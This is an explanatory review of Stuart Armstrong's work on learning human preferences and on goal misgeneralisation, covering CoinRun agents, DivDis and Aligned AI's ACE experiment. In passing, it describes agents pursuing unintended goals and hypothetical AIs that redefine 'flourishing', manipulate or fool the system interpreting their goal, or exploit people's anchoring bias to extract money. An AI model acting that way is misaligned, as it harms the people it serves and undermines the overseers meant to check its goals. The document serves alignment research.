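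Psychologists have already done much of this work in their papers. The fifth subproject, which grew out of a conversation with Matija Franklin and Rebecca Gorman, would use those papers as training data. Armstrong's example is a well-known study of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's judgements. Students said whether they would buy each of several products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would actually pay. The digits influenced the amounts they gave. The study called this an irrational bias. Nobody thinks of it as a preference for naming numbers close to those one has just heard, although it could be described that way.

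Armstrong proposed fine-tuning a language model such as GPT-3 on real psychology papers, so that it could write a paper's commentary when given only the experiment and its results. The model could then write the same kind of commentary on experiments that nobody had run, or on everyday situations. This commentary would supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from behaviour alone.

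So far this connects only text to text. The AI would also have to turn real situations into descriptions, which Armstrong considered tricky but learnable from how people describe things. And it would have to link words like "bias" and "preference" to actual biases and preferences, which he thought easy. He was probably too optimistic about the second step. Psychologists disagree about which departures from textbook rationality are mistakes, so the model would learn a profession's conventions along with judgements that most people share.

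Armstrong's post drew no comments on the Alignment Forum. He came closest to trying the idea in a later post, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had questioned the practical importance of the impossibility result, saying it would be ridiculous to think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but replied that the context makes it ridiculous, and that he himself had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed.

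Armstrong gave GPT-3 two scenarios in which Kasparov made a weak queen move, one while playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and the other while encouraging his young daughter to play. GPT-3's output was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game, and that in the second he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying herself. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned many of people's assumptions about goals and mistakes, and that researchers can use these to infer goals from behaviour.

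A few prompts about familiar situations are weak evidence for that. One commenter got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but only "creative but unhelpful" answers from the original version. Some of the assumptions may therefore depend on whose feedback OpenAI used. Another commenter doubted that text often states people's true goals alongside their actions. They suggested using the model to predict behaviour from goals instead, then searching for the goals that best explain what a person did. This would still rely on the model's assumptions about how goals lead to actions, but once those are fixed, the AI can rule out the opposite explanation, that Kasparov wants to lose and keeps failing.

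Armstrong worried mainly about AIs acting on goals stated in words. An AI told to "ensure human flourishing" could make the goal easier to achieve by shifting the meaning of "flourishing". A commenter replied that this is a problem only if the same system both pursues the goal and interprets it. Armstrong answered that with two separate systems, the one pursuing the goal may manipulate or fool the one interpreting it.

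### Predicting choices

Researchers have since trained language models on large numbers of psychology experiments, though their aim was to predict what participants do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model on data from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about that interpretation.

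Even perfect predictions of people's behaviour wouldn't identify their preferences, because they would leave open which choices are mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Centaur learns from participants' choices, whereas Armstrong's proposal depends on the authors' commentary about those choices. The same ambiguity arises in one of Centaur's own experiments, where participants sometimes chose an option with fewer positive ratings overall because a more reliable expert had rated it positively. Binz and colleagues could describe this behaviour accurately as a weighted mixture of two rules of thumb, but the weights don't show whether people would endorse choosing that way.

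Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tried to get closer to what people value. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which life in a pair of life stories they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. Asking this way avoids some of the errors in everyday behaviour, such as not wearing a seatbelt despite considering life priceless. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

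A model can pass this test by predicting what most people would choose, without any information about the particular person. If 70% of people prefer the first of two lives, a model that always sides with the majority matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to existing ways of studying preferences.

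Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warned in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They also saw a danger in an AI that can tell the two apart, because it could exploit the irrationalities. For example, an AI that understood the anchoring study correctly could get customers to pay more by mentioning a large number first.

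## Can an AI find the different goals that fit its training data?

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels that OpenAI created in 2018 to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen before. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid monsters and other hazards, and gets its only reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

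A team at the 2021 AI Safety Camp moved the coin to see which of the two goals agents had learned. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported the results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, three months before Armstrong's sequence began (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). With the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking it up only if it was in their way.

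In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. But its critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So the training data fit at least three goals (get the coin, go right, reach the wall), and two parts of the same system had learned different wrong ones.

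In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training data fit both goals.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, a term Rohin Shah proposed. It differs from the CoastRunners case, where the agent scored highly on a flawed reward. Here the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly on it in the new levels while playing competently. Let R be the intended reward and R′ the reward that the agent appears to pursue. If π is the agent's policy and π(R) is a policy that maximises R, then goal misgeneralisation means that

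in training: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in the new environment: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

This version comes from Armstrong's later CoinRun paper. Langosco and colleagues use a more elaborate definition to separate misgeneralisation from plain incompetence. They ask whether the agent's behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal or more like following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small gridworld, a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed under this test, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. They admit the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

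When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. But designers can use this fix only if they already suspect that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, and if they can supply the correct reward in the altered levels.

### Armstrong's proposal

Armstrong wanted an algorithm that would find, by itself, the different goals that fit an AI's training data. Shah and Ramana Kumar had suggested the problem to him, and he presented it as a simpler version of the immobile agent's task. In his motivating example, another case of wireheading, an agent trained on videos of happy humans makes more such videos for itself to watch. It can't choose to make real humans happy instead unless that is among the goals it considers.

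The same problem arises in image classification. Suppose an AI learns to tell huskies from lions using labelled photographs in which one class is mostly white and the other mostly brown. The simplest classifier that fits probably goes by colour. Armstrong suggested also giving the AI many unlabelled images, from which it could work out which features of images are important. It would then use those features to train several classifiers on the original labels. Ideally, one would go by colour, another by landscape and another by animal.

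He listed five research aims:

1. Generate multiple policies from the same data.
2. Generate multiple simple reward functions or classifiers from the same data.
3. Make sure that these are independent of each other, which requires a general definition of independence.
4. See whether they "span" the possible rewards, so that ideally every possible reward function is some function of the simple ones.
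5. Extend the approach beyond CoinRun and image classification to reward data in general.

One commenter proposed training the reward functions in sequence and penalising each for relying on the parts of the image that the earlier ones relied on most. If the first function relied on the right-hand wall, the second would have to use something else, such as the coin. Another commenter doubted that this was necessary, arguing that if a network can classify the images in many equally good ways, then an ensemble (several networks trained from different random starting points) should already include a variety of them. A third thought it might be better to steer the agent's attention towards the coin directly, but noted that an agent trained to disregard walls may learn less about them.

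Armstrong's team also offered LessWrong readers $50 for the first relevant reference and $100 for the best. They wanted a neural-network design that would produce both the coin reward and the go-right reward from the game data alone. Methods that start from a list of possible rewards, or from a list of features that includes the coin, didn't count. One reader pointed to earlier work that trained an ensemble of reward models and collected more human feedback when the models' predictions differed. The reader wasn't sure this would help, because a coin model and a wall model make identical predictions on the training levels. The team awarded the $50.

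### DivDis

Five months after Armstrong's post, Lee, Yao and Finn at Stanford published DivDis, a method that does much of what he wanted for classifiers (*Diversify and Disambiguate*, 2022). Their running example is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis trains one network with several output "heads", each of which has to classify the labelled photographs correctly. The heads also get unlabelled photographs from a new setting, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis trains the heads to answer independently of each other on these unlabelled photographs.

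The measure of dependence is mutual information. If p(a, b) is how often the first head answers a while the second answers b, then the penalty, in bits, is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled photographs. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background then produce each pair of answers a quarter of the time, and I = 0. Two heads that always agree have I = 1, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same features.

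In the second stage, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the labelled data. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, or 36.0% when it could use the same labels to choose its best member. This counts strongly against the commenter who expected random starting points to supply enough variety. Lee and colleagues explain that every member of an ensemble has the same bias towards simple features. A rival method that pushes models to respond to different features, much as the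 first commenter had suggested, did no better at 33.4%, although Lee and colleagues implemented it themselves.

DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the rival features often appear separately. If most of the unlabelled cows also stood on grass, correct heads for animal and background would often agree, and the training would penalise them. Its performance also varies by dataset. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, while an existing method reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it using group labels.

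### Aligned AI

By then Armstrong had made the problem the basis of a company, Aligned AI, which he co-founded with Rebecca Gorman. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the company describes it as a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose) that launched in February 2022. That March, Armstrong told the forum that it would develop scalable solutions to the alignment problem and distribute them to the developers of powerful AI. To explain why it wasn't a charity, Gorman recalled that Armstrong used to tell her companies like DeepMind and OpenAI would build alignment research into their systems, and she would ask about everybody else.

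The plan was for an AI to generate the different goals that fit its training data and then choose safely among them, for instance by pursuing both real happiness and more videos of happiness. The company would first sell the technique for more limited systems, which would become cautious and ask for guidance when their goals were ambiguous.

One reader of the founding announcement, who knew Armstrong's earlier work, complained that he seemed to be promising a solution without saying what was new. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment and that recent success in generating some key concepts suggested it was ripe for progress. Another reader asked how he would know when he had solved it. He answered that he would need to know how the algorithm works inside and prove theorems about it, and that looking at its behaviour wouldn't be enough.

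In 2022 the company released a benchmark of faces overlaid with words, based on Armstrong's wireheading example. Entrants had to separate the expression from the text. They could cheat by cropping the images and training one classifier on the face and another on the word, so the company asked them not to use their own knowledge of the features this way. Koen Holtman agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that if he were buying a safety product, he would want its makers to use everything they knew about the problem. The company accepted the point and described the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that would alert engineers when a deployed system's features splintered, in addition to whatever the engineers had built in themselves.

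### The ACE experiment

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) presented the company's answer to CoinRun in *CoinRun*. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that only moved right, jumped right or moved down and right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, mistakenly described this baseline as random actions.

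Another agent used ACE, the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It also began in ordinary levels, where it learned which situations earn a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. There it moved mostly right, received no reward, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "go right" and the other "get the coin".

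Armstrong and colleagues tried two ways of choosing. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the main ACE agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and picked the one that showed the right goal. This choice gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, scoring itself with the chosen reward function.

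| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares how far each agent exceeded the rate at which an agent would get the coin by accident, which was 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. Subtracting that rate makes some sense, but the standard agent's margin is so small that the ratio exaggerates the difference. Armstrong and colleagues think this small margin may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, in which case it doesn't measure coin-seeking. ACE got the coin about a fifth more often than the standard agent and still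 missed it in 28% of levels.

The improvement seems to come from a different goal. In one level, both agents jump over the coin. The ACE agent then goes back for it, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. In another level, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left, but the ACE agent goes straight to the coin and so ends the level before the monsters can reach it.

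It is harder to tell how much of the result is due to ACE. Its agent saw levels with the coin out of place and trained on more of them, while the standard agent did neither. The extra training was tiny next to the standard agent's 200 million steps, so it probably doesn't explain much by itself. The unlabelled levels matter more, since they provide the only evidence that the coin isn't always at the right-hand wall. A fairer comparison would have given another method the same levels and the same human choice. DivDis was an obvious candidate. Armstrong and colleagues discuss it as related work and say they knew of nobody who had applied such methods to reinforcement learning, but they didn't run it themselves.

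They also give only a single coin rate for each agent and don't show how much the rates vary between training runs. Because ACE is proprietary, the paper doesn't explain how ACE finds its two candidates, so outsiders can't check whether the method contains assumptions that happen to suit CoinRun. This falls well short of the standard Armstrong had set a year earlier, that confidence should come from understanding an algorithm's insides.

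The result fully meets only the second of Armstrong's five aims, and only for CoinRun, where ACE produced two reward functions that fit the same data. It partly meets the first, because choosing different functions leads to different policies. The paper doesn't define independence, so DivDis, which measures mutual information, made more visible progress on the third aim. Armstrong and colleagues also don't show that their two candidates span the possible rewards. Langosco and colleagues had already found a third, reaching the wall. An agent with many candidates would need more than one bit of human help.

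There is little evidence on the fifth aim. Armstrong reported that ACE could also separate smiles from frowns when every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. This is a good test of whether ACE can overcome a bias towards simple features, since bar colour is much easier to learn than expression. But it is another case with two clearly distinct candidate features, expression and bar colour.

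Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that the company had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. Armstrong told him that the agent already made good progress with half of the 50 exploratory levels, and that the aim was for it to work out the right goal the first time it met unfamiliar data. That would be much harder. An agent can safely explore 50 CoinRun levels to learn that the coin can move, but a self-driving car could hit pedestrians while learning this way.

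### Goal misgeneralisation since 2023

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for training levels that expose a wrong goal. An agent's "regret" in a level is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Agents are ordinarily trained to do well on average. If only one level in a thousand puts the cheese outside the corner of the maze, an agent that always runs to the corner has an almost perfect average. The paper's method adds an adversary that searches for the levels with the highest regret and makes the agent train on those. An agent that ignores the cheese will then meet more and more levels in which the cheese is outside the corner.

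They proved that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in any new mix of the same levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee if the revealing levels are rare enough. In their cheese-in-the-corner maze, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were revealing, while the regret-based methods needed 1% or less. The best combination worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it relied on a program that calculated each level's maximum reward exactly. With a more realistic estimate of regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated environment.

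Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can provide a reliable reward in the unusual levels, whereas the ACE agent had none there. They suggest that future work should treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels, which would bring the two approaches together. They still call goal misgeneralisation a "critical, open problem".

A commenter on the ACE announcement thought that capable AIs might largely solve the problem themselves, because an AI good enough to do science would notice that two goals fit its past rewards and would run an experiment or ask a person. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) disagrees that capability is enough. He distinguishes between knowing which course of action people would consider best and following it. For example, a clever CoinRun agent could understand that its designers wanted it to get the coin and still keep running to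 the right.

Aligned AI was still active in November 2025, when it was posting on social media about OpenAI's finances and promoting a podcast in which Gorman discusses how technology companies keep their models opaque (Aligned AI, 2025). In 2026 Armstrong began looking for people and money for a new research programme or company that would build on the work at Aligned AI. Its systems would first recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters for their values, then work out which concepts apply, and then decide what to do. He favours a company partly because he expects the research to make AIs more capable as well as safer, and a company can keep dangerous results private. But outsiders can't test results that are kept private, which is already a problem with ACE.

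Armstrong has also become more sceptical of the kind of test he proposed in 2021. In one such test, every photograph of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, and ACE passed by separating "darkness" from "tankiness". But he now thinks a well-trained image model could probably pass too, just because its training data included enough tanks and forests in all kinds of weather. He therefore wants new benchmarks to control what information an algorithm can use.
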